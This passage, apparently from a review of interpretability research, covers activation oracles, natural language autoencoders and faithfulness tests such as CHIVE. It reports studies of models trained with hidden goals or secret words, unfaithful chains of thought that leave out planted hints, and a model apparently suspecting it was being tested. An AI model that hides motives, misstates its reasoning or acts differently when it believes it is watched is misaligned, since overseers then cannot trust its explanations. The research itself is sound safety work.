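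| Context prediction | Between 1 and 20 tokens in a row | The 1 to 20 tokens that came just before or after them |

Context prediction needs no labels, so any collection of text can supply more examples.

The researchers then tested the oracles on models with hidden behaviours. They used 20 versions of the language model Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to help a user guess a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle had been trained only on the original Gemma, but it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing method that looked inside the model. For a version of Llama 3.3 70B that secretly followed coded instructions, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such method. On models fine-tuned to give bad advice, the oracle did about as well as an existing method, and both usually identified the subject of the advice, such as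 risky investments.

The secret word appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply, so these results show that an oracle can recover information that a transcript doesn't contain. But methods without access to the activations can sometimes recover it too, for example by having the model continue a message that begins "The secret is". Karvonen and colleagues matched or beat the best of these methods on two of three secret-keeping tasks.

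### Vague and invented answers

Oracles often give wrong answers, and their training doesn't teach them to express doubt. Many of their answers are also too vague to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) cites a study by Jakkli and colleagues in which this was true of about half of the free-text answers.

Even a correct, specific answer may reveal nothing about the target's inner workings. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which an oracle uses the activations to work out what text the target was processing, then answers from that text, as an outside interpreter could.

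Bauer and colleagues thought that the original training questions encouraged vague answers and guessing, because they asked about a complicated prompt whose details might not be present in the activations. They had a language model write new questions from the target's chains of thought. The model split each chain in two and wrote a question about the second part that might be answerable from the activations of the first part, but not from the text of the first part. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on a set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance level. The answers became more specific, but they still often included invented details.

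A listener would therefore benefit from knowing when to trust an answer. Torrielli and colleagues asked four oracles 6,000 questions each about secret words and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. They also tried asking the same question 20 times and using the share of answers that agreed as the confidence. In one example, where the secret word was "blue", the oracle gave 100% confidence for both a correct and a wrong answer, while the agreement was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one.

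The last two columns of this table show how often a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The rate expected by chance is 50%.

| Model explained | Written answers that were correct | Stated confidence | Agreement over 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 52% | 83% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 40% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 50% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 53% | 89% |

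The stated number was useless for all four oracles. The Gemma 2 9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Bauer and colleagues also found agreement between repeated attempts useful. When they kept only answers on which at least 80% of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% were correct, compared with 46.6% of all answers, but they had to discard about four-fifths of the cases.

The oracles also had more information than their sentences conveyed. Nearly all the wrong answers gave a generic word such as "secret" or "password" instead of one of the 20 possible secret words. The oracles were right 53% to 65% of the time when Torrielli and colleagues made them choose from the 20 words. This requires a list of possible answers, which an investigator looking for an unknown motive won't have.

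### Blind spots

Agreement measures only how stable an answer is, and an oracle with a systematic fault will repeat the same mistake. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports such a fault in oracles trained on models that were already hiding a word. Training an oracle on a model that hides "moon" made it worse at detecting "moon".

The effect was clearest for models that gave hints about their word and had been fine-tuned only on the guessing game. An oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model hiding a different word did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a model hiding the same word did so 35% of the time. For models that refused to discuss their word, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

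A simple classifier could still detect the word in the failing oracle's own activations, so the oracle had the information but didn't report it. A plausible reason is that the word was present throughout training, so mentioning it never helped the oracle answer a question. An interpreter trained on a delivery robot whose battery was always low would likewise not need to learn to mention the battery. An oracle's failure to mention something is therefore weak evidence that it is absent.

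### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

An oracle must be trained on questions with known answers, and its user must know what to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids both requirements. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then restore it. Here the compressed form is English text, and the autoencoder consists of two copies of the target model. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone.

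If V(h) is the verbalizer's description of an activation h, and R is the reconstructor, training tries to minimise

loss = average of |h − R(V(h))|²

This is the average squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The reconstructor learns to rebuild more accurately, and the verbalizer is rewarded for descriptions that make this possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

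FVE = 1 − loss / average of |h − m|²

Here m is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced m would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if always producing m gave an average squared error of 10 and using the descriptions reduced it to 3, the score would be 0.7.

These formulas don't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text degenerated into nonsense while the score went up. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read pieces of text and written what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They also penalized the verbalizer for drifting from its initial style. The descriptions read like accounts of a model's thinking partly because the verbalizer learned from another model's guesses about what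 a model would be thinking.

After this preparation, the score was typically 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three versions of Claude. Shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly. This suggests the reconstructor used the ordinary meaning of the words and not a hidden code.

### Why Claude answered in Russian

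Anthropic used these descriptions to investigate an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. But the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before Claude used it and hardly ever mentioned the other four.

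The researchers suspected that Claude had learned to guess the user's "real" native language. It could have learned this from training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. These examples support the explanation independently of the descriptions, but testing whether Claude would have behaved the same way without them would require retraining the model with those examples removed.

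The method also helped in a test with a known answer. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, reports that an AI investigator with access to the descriptions but not the training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

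Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the method's descriptions often include details that aren't in the text, such as the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" in a description of a couplet about a carrot. These errors didn't become less common during training, and the writing got worse. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it could also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. The researchers advise reading for recurring themes and confirming any finding by another method.

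### What a good reconstruction shows

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to treating the reconstruction score as a test of whether an explanation is true. Their reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. The score depends only on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
2. To get a close match, a description has to identify the right activation.
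3. A description can identify the right activation and still make a false claim about what it does.
4. If the false claim moves the rebuilt activation no further from the original than the true one would, both descriptions get the same score.
5. A high score therefore can't establish that the claim about what the activation does is true.

One example is a description of a state that "fires on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'" and is "the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the part about the words to rebuild the state. If so, the score might not change if someone deleted the part about bad news or replaced it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. Researchers could tell these accounts apart by changing the state and watching the output, because the accounts imply different effects.

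The first two steps follow from how the method works. The third is hard to deny, since people can identify a colleague by his coat and still be wrong about his job. Evidence could matter for the fourth. If true claims usually led to better reconstructions than false ones, the score would be a rough guide to truth, though not a guarantee of it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence of this kind. Deleting a single true claim from a description generally harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one, which is what Šekrst and Geld would expect if the score rewards closeness to the subject. The pattern was too noisy to judge individual claims reliably. All the deleted claims were about the text the model had read, so the test doesn't cover claims about what the model was doing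 with that text.

A better defence of these descriptions is that editing them has changed the model's behaviour. In one experiment, Claude was about to write the second line of a couplet, and the description of one of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activations. About half the time, Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it instead of "rabbit", so the description had evidently captured something that affected the rhyme.

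Šekrst and Geld accept this result but point out that the evidence comes from the change in Claude's output, not from the reconstruction score. They also argue that such experiments can leave open what the state is. In another experiment, Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Claude gave even numbers when the user asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often. This shows that the state influenced the choice, but the state could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain kind of number.

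The objection concerns what the score can prove, and Šekrst and Geld ran no experiment to measure how often the descriptions are wrong about a state's role. The objection matters most when there is no other way to check a description. In a test of whether Claude would do damage while writing code, the descriptions suggested 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, although it never wrote this. The figure for real conversations was under 1%. Making test prompts more realistic generally lowered such figures, which would happen if the descriptions were right, but also if the state only registered artificial wording. There is no record of what Claude believed that could settle which explanation is correct.

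### Checking one claim at a time

A description usually contains several claims, and a single score for all of them can hide the false ones. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) proposes judging each claim separately. The test changes one claim to a false alternative and leaves the rest unchanged. If the activation rebuilt from the edited description is clearly less accurate, the reconstruction depended on that claim, and the paper calls the claim "grounded".

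Dingeto applied this test to 1,517 specific claims from a publicly released autoencoder for the language model Qwen 2.5 7B. The autoencoder's reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This scale measures direction, so the score isn't comparable with the fraction of variance explained. The test found only about 2% of the claims to be grounded, which is a lower bound because it misses many claims that do matter. When a topic was known to be present in the activation, the test detected it only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions preserved the reconstruction score, but hiding the words that carried their content destroyed it, so the score seems to reflect the general subject far more than the details.

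A grounded claim can also be false. Dingeto built small artificial stories in which the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false wordings that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. Two colleagues who used "Tuesday" to mean "the left sensor" would similarly understand each other but mislead everyone else. Dingeto exposed the codes by giving the descriptions to a separately trained reconstructor. The share of false wordings that were grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still helped reconstruction.

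Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model so that simple classifiers can read certain chosen facts from its activations. Anyone can then check a description's claims about those facts against a classifier. On a small language model, the classifier scored a random true claim above a random false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without this training. The method requires retraining the model and deciding in advance which facts matter. It also checks only whether a claim matches what the activation contains, not whether that content caused the model's answer, which was Šekrst and Geld's concern.

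To test a claim about what a state does, Šekrst and Geld suggest building on the rabbit experiment. A researcher would edit only that claim in the explanation. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the score gives the claim no support, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If it does change, the researcher can add the difference to the model's activations and see whether the output changes as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld also want the claim about a state's role kept in a separate field from the words that identify the state. The explanation in their example might then read "Active on apologetic words. Possible role, not tested: softening bad news."

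### What a non-expert can take from a description

Even a true description of a state may not explain an action. Suppose an interpreter reads the delivery robot's memory while the robot is stopped in the corridor and reports, "It is carrying a parcel for ward 6." The report is correct, but the robot would have stopped with any parcel. The nurse needs to know about a state that made a difference to the stop, and she can't tell from a correct description whether the state it describes did. Whether such descriptions help people predict what a model will do is a separate question.

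In one of Anthropic's investigations, descriptions of Claude's internal states helped researchers find the reason for its answer. A user asked Claude to solve a simple sum with a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the difference. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. The researchers then traced which internal states had influenced the reply, and found that the earlier answer had influenced it more than the tool's result. Someone who asks why Claude didn't report the tool's answer can be told that it had already worked out 491 and relied on that.

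A non-expert who read only the raw descriptions might have reached a more alarming conclusion, because some of them referred to deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that these references appeared only at the token where Claude gave the answer, not before it, and concluded that Claude had registered the mismatch and had not been planning to deceive anyone. To reach that conclusion, they needed to know which token each description belonged to and what the other descriptions contained.

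The way developers present the method can encourage misreadings. Anthropic subtitled its announcement "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", though it warned that the explanations can be wrong. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who takes the subtitle literally will treat a description as testimony, or treat the absence of a suspicious description as proof of innocence. The search for the hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5 shows why the second inference is unsafe. An autoencoder that read a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned the motive. Others that read a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the model's odd habits but never the motive behind them.

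## Testing whether an explanation is true of the system

Self-explanations, simulations and descriptions of internal states can all be wrong. To compare them, researchers need a test that works for explanations from any source.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what caused the action, and plausible if the listener finds it convincing. If a robot always announces "Something is in my way" when it stops, its explanation is plausible but not faithful when it stops because of a low battery. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* follows Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg in defining faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process.

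For the delivery robot, we could measure faithfulness directly by checking a description against all 16 pairs of readings. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this, and its explanations are sentences that someone has to interpret before using them to predict its behavior. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. According to the thesis, these tests rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary between tasks and models.

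### Planted hints

One common test checks whether an explanation mentions a cause that researchers introduced themselves. They add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and run the model several times with the cue and several times without it. If the cue changes the answer, it was a cause by the but-for test, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Researchers using this method have found that reasoning models often leave out the cue that changed their answer.

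The test covers only the cause that the researchers planted, so an explanation can pass and still be wrong about everything else. An explainer that always names the planted cause will also score well if the test includes only cases where that cause mattered. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, showed Claude Opus 4.8 the verdicts that other models had given on personal disputes from Reddit after the user added an opinion. Opus attributed every verdict to the user's opinion, including those the opinion hadn't changed, so it did no better than chance overall.

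*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds that planted hints sway newer models less often, so the test reveals less and less about them. Success with hints also may not carry over to other questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

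### Predicting the effect of a change

Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict what the system would do if the input were changed. Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2023. In the version most later studies use, a person or another model sees a question and the system's answer, then guesses how the system would answer a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers ask the system the new question and compare its answer with both guesses.

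Mayne and colleagues turn the improvement into a score called normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The score is the share of the possible improvement in predictions that the explanation achieves. It is 1 if the explanation leads to perfect predictions, 0 if it doesn't help, and negative if it makes predictions worse.

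Suppose a predictor has seen the delivery robot stop with readings of 2 and 2 and a full battery, and has to predict what it will do for the other 15 pairs. Without an explanation, she assumes that it stops if either reading is 2 or more, and gets 9 right. The porter's description, "It stops when the left reading is 2 or more", raises this to 11:

NSG = (11/15 − 9/15) / (1 − 9/15) = 2/6 ≈ 0.33

Other explanations give different scores:

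| What she hears | When she predicts a stop | Right out of 15 | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Something was near it" | Either reading is above 0 | 6 | −0.50 |
| "It stops when the left reading is 2 or more" | The left reading is 2 or more | 11 | 0.33 |
| "The walls were too close on both sides" | Both readings are 2 or more | 13 | 0.67 |
| "It stops when the readings add up to 4 or more" | The sum is 4 or more | 15 | 1.00 |

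The porter's description is false, but it scores above zero because it is closer to the truth than her own guess. If she had already assumed that both readings must be 2 or more, she would have got 13 right unaided, and the same description would have scored −1. The score therefore depends on both the explanation and what the predictor already believes.

The result also depends on which changed questions are asked. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model compares weights and concludes that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. If the new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor needs the weight the model assigns to the bill, which the explanation didn't cover.

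### Explanations from 18 language models

The February 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model chose between two answers to a question and explained its choice. The questions came from seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees who might resign, incomes, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. The changed question was another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. This gave 7,000 pairs of questions. Five language models served as predictors.

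Every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is an NSG of 11% to 36.5%. The best explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Averaged over the models, the NSG was highest for diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for the moral dilemmas (6%).

No explanation could have scored 100%, because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Even predicting Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have scored only 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for its explanations.

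For between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and explained that the numbers were equal and it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so this reasonable-sounding principle can't have been the whole reason for the first choice.

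Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family. If any sensible explanation worked equally well, the swap should have made no difference.

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
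| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models' own explanations helped predictors more than explanations from other models did, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But the other models' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the same gain, so the predictors could have learned most of what they did without the model's own explanations.

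*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar result for reading comprehension. Hong and Roth gave GPT-5 mini the chain of thought that Llama 3 8B had written for one question about a passage, and asked it to predict Llama's answer to another. The chain of thought raised the share of exact matches by 24.0 percentage points. Llama's chains of thought also raised the share by an average of 18.2 points when GPT-5 mini predicted other models' answers, presumably because they contained useful information about the passage.

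### People as predictors

The predictors in these experiments were all language models. Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) tested people too. They collected explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" They produced follow-up questions in seven ways, three using language models and the others using controlled changes, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

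Explanations improved the accuracy of a weaker predictor model by about 30 percentage points on average, and that of a stronger one by about 15. The 28 human volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's answers, improved from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5% by the formula above. Their confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 5-point scale.

The sample was small, and the effect varied with the kind of follow-up question, from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6. But confidence rose a lot while accuracy hardly rose, which is what we would expect from explanations that are more plausible than informative. One participant reasoned that the model had compared mail carriers to people in more dangerous jobs, so it would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth use this case to show how a persuasive detail can lead someone away from a correct guess. They also state that explanations can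 help with prediction without being faithful.

The difference between people and models also makes it risky to use models as stand-ins for people. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how text classifiers would label new texts. On several datasets, the predictors agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time after seeing only the task description and class names. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. The predictors had apparently labelled the texts themselves and made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

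The explanations then made little difference. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against "dentist" and another gave "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as evidence for it, but their average scores were the same. Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" stopped the predictors from solving the task directly, but it introduced another shortcut. The best-scoring explanation only revealed which name each label stood for, so it contained no information about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including an explanation of this kind for comparison, along with more cases that the system gets wrong.

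### CHIVE

Most of these tests use questions that researchers chose in advance. CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in August 2026, looks for puzzling behaviour in ordinary use and then finds out what drives it. It works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The language model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
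2. **Screen.** Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** An AI agent edits the prompt to test possible causes. After each edit, it collects 30 new answers, and a separate model counts how many show the behaviour.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

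Collecting 30 answers matters because language models choose their words partly at random, so a single answer could change for reasons unrelated to the edit. An investigation costs about two dollars.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google, to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min): multiply a random fraction by max, round down, then add min.

With the values 10 and 2, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma's answer gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, although it usually described each step of the arithmetic correctly. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

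The agent also tried other edits:

| Edit | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max", to "a" | 17% |
| Rename only "min", to "offset" | 7% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Show the function without the surrounding program | 93% |
| Add a comment on what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

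Renaming either parameter prevented most of the mistakes, so Gemma usually went wrong only when both names were present, just as the robot needed both readings of 2 to stop. "Upper" and "lower", which also suggest the ends of a range, caused the mistake less often. The rest of the program made no real difference. We could tell a non-expert, "The names 'max' and 'min' misled it about what the function does", and they could check this by renaming the parameters.

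The agent's written report is less reliable than its measurements. The agent rejected the idea that Gemma was ignoring a bug to seem helpful, because the mistake still occurred in 43% of answers when the user asked for bugs. But that request halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues score everything against the measured effects of the edits, rather than treating the reports as correct answers.

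CHIVE can also detect an unfaithful chain of thought without a planted hint. Asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show listed, every time and wrote that it had been a big hit. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. Like the shoppers who chose stockings, Qwen gave a sensible reason and left out the effect of position.

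### Activation readers gave no help

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three tools that read activations: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders break an activation down into a small number of labelled features. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles, and three had worked on natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail.

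The experiments were turned into claims, such as "renaming the parameters would change how often the mistake occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. The false claims were hard to dismiss because each came from an edit the agent had chosen to try.

A predictor model read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could also use one of the tools up to five times. For 1,294 claims about Gemma, the table shows how often the predictor gave a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. Guessing would give 50%.

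| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.9% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 78.4% | 65.4% | 74.6% |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini worse. More tool calls and better instructions didn't change this. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either.

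The descriptions usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never presented one as the cause of the other. Among 479 claims where the edit had mattered, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions made the connection explicit in three. The predictor had to guess the connection from which concepts appeared near each other, and was sometimes wrong. In one case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions were full of famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a famous streamer and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the descriptions, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

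These tools did well in earlier tests with secret words and hidden motives. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that training a model to hide something leaves unusual content in its activations that is missing from the prompt, so a tool only has to detect that content. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually something in the prompt, which the predictor already has, and the hard part is working out which of the many things in the prompt mattered.

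Defenders of these tools say they are mainly useful for suggesting explanations, which researchers then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues checked this with four cases from the work on natural language autoencoders. They gave older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For Claude's replies in Russian, Opus 4.1 guessed the faulty training data first in 9 of 10 attempts. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier, but the result suggests that choosing between explanations is often harder than thinking of them.

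### Training models to predict their own changes

Karvonen and colleagues also used the claims as training data. They showed a model its own conversation, asked whether a given edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to answer yes or no to match the measured result. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

Both models improved on new claims, including claims about a different kind of conversation, in which an AI auditor puts the model in difficult situations. They did about as well as Opus 4.8, which had no such training and saw only the conversation. The training also carried over to planted hints, which it hadn't included. This table shows how often each model said that removing the hint would change its answer:

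| Model and hint | When it would: before → after training | When it wouldn't: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, cue in an exam question | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, cue in an exam question | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always said yes when asked whether a hint had mattered. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, which worded the question differently, it tended to say no. After training, its replies depended on whether the hint had mattered, though on exam questions it still often said yes when the hint had not.

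A non-expert is more likely to ask "Why did you do that?" than to suggest an edit, and training models to answer this question gave mixed results. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the models on the agents' full explanations, the larger model's accuracy in saying whether a hint had caused its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model's didn't improve. On the other claims, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but made strong predictors worse, because the effects the explanations confidently described were often wrong.

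To look for privileged access, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and about each other, using the same amount of data each time. Each model did as well on claims about the other as the other did on claims about itself, so there was no sign of privileged access.

### Why the February result is different

Mayne and colleagues found that untrained models' explanations help predictors. But in the CHIVE experiments, explanations from the two untrained Qwen models did not help any of the five predictors, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8. The predictors in Mayne and colleagues' February study were not the strongest models available, but that can't fully explain the difference, because CHIVE's weaker predictors got no help either.

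Karvonen and colleagues think the tasks may account for the difference. In February, the models made ordinary judgements from a short list of facts about a patient or an employee, and the important facts were often the ones anyone would cite. CHIVE deliberately selected unexpected behaviour, so an ordinary explanation is more likely to be wrong. The predictors also had different information. In February, they saw only the model's choice between two answers, so almost any explanation would have added something. CHIVE's predictors saw the model's whole response, which could already reveal much of its reasoning.

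The disagreement about privileged access may be smaller than it looks. In the February study, models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 NSG points higher than other models' explanations. The study's overall gains suggest that unaided predictors were wrong about 30% of the time, in which case this advantage amounts to only about one percentage point of accuracy. CHIVE's test for Qwen used about 1,500 claims, and its comparison of the trained Qwen with Opus on those claims had a margin of error of about 2 points either way. It could easily have missed an advantage as small as the one in the February study.

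CHIVE is harder to reconcile with the results of Li and colleagues, who used the same two models and found an advantage of 7 to 25 points on questions about hints. Karvonen and colleagues are uncertain why, but suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model facing more varied questions may need more training before privileged access shows. The February advantage may also come from something simpler than access to internal states. A model's explanations may reflect its general habits, such as giving more weight to age than other models do. These habits would help a predictor even if the model had learned to describe them without observing anything about the particular decision.

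### When prediction isn't enough

An explanation can predict a system's behaviour perfectly and still describe the wrong mechanism. The explanation "It adds up the readings and stops if the total is 4 or more" has an NSG of 1 for both the delivery robot and the robot that looks up each pair in a table and never adds anything. More generally, Šekrst and Geld point out that a behavioural test can only distinguish between explanations that imply different behaviour.

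The explanation of Gemma's mistake has the same kind of gap. The names "max" and "min" might have led Gemma to repeat a standard description of functions that pick a number between two limits, or to misread what the parameters do in this one. Both accounts predict that renaming the parameters would help, so an improvement wouldn't show which is true. Karvonen and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their explanations to which parts of the prompt matter. That is often all a listener needs, but someone trying to repair Gemma would need to know more.

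Testing a claim about the mechanism requires intervening inside the system. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers had found an internal feature for Texas that became active before Claude answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". If Claude had recalled the answer directly from "Dallas", the replacement should have made no difference, so the experiment could have disproved the explanation that Claude identified the state first.

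CHIVE didn't let the tools make interventions of this kind, because a predictor that can change the prompt or the activations can produce the answer instead of predicting it. Its results therefore don't apply to methods that intervene, and they cover only behaviour that depends on something an investigator can edit. Anyone with access to the model can check such a case by making the edit, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, so a tool that predicts the result isn't useful in itself.

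Karvonen and colleagues want tools for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether Claude behaved well because it suspected a test or was only responding to artificial wording. They argue that a tool's failure on checkable questions is a bad sign for its answers to uncheckable ones. This is reasonable when both kinds of question depend on how a model interprets its prompt, as in many of their cases. The argument is weaker for states that the prompt doesn't reveal, because the same tools did well on such states in the tests with secret words. A tool that passed CHIVE would deserve more trust about Claude's suspicions, but only to the extent that detecting a suspicion is like working out why Gemma misread a function.

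## Testing whether the listener has understood, and what the rules require

A listener may misinterpret even a faithful explanation, or believe she has understood it when she hasn't. Researchers therefore have to test people as well as machines, and they measure several things.

### Prediction, action, satisfaction and trust

| Measure | What it covers | For the nurse and the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
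| Prediction | Whether the listener can tell what the system will do next | Does she know whether it will stop in the next corridor? |
| Action | Whether she does better at a task that involves the system | Does she move the robot, charge it or call a technician? |
| Satisfaction | Whether she finds the explanation good | Does she call the answer clear and complete? |
| Trust | How far she relies on the system | Does she let it carry urgent medicine unattended? |

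An answer can do well on one measure and badly on another. If the robot announces that its battery is low, the nurse can predict that it will stay where it is, but she can't fix the problem unless she knows where the charger is. If someone tells her to hold down a restart button, she may get the robot moving without learning why it stopped.

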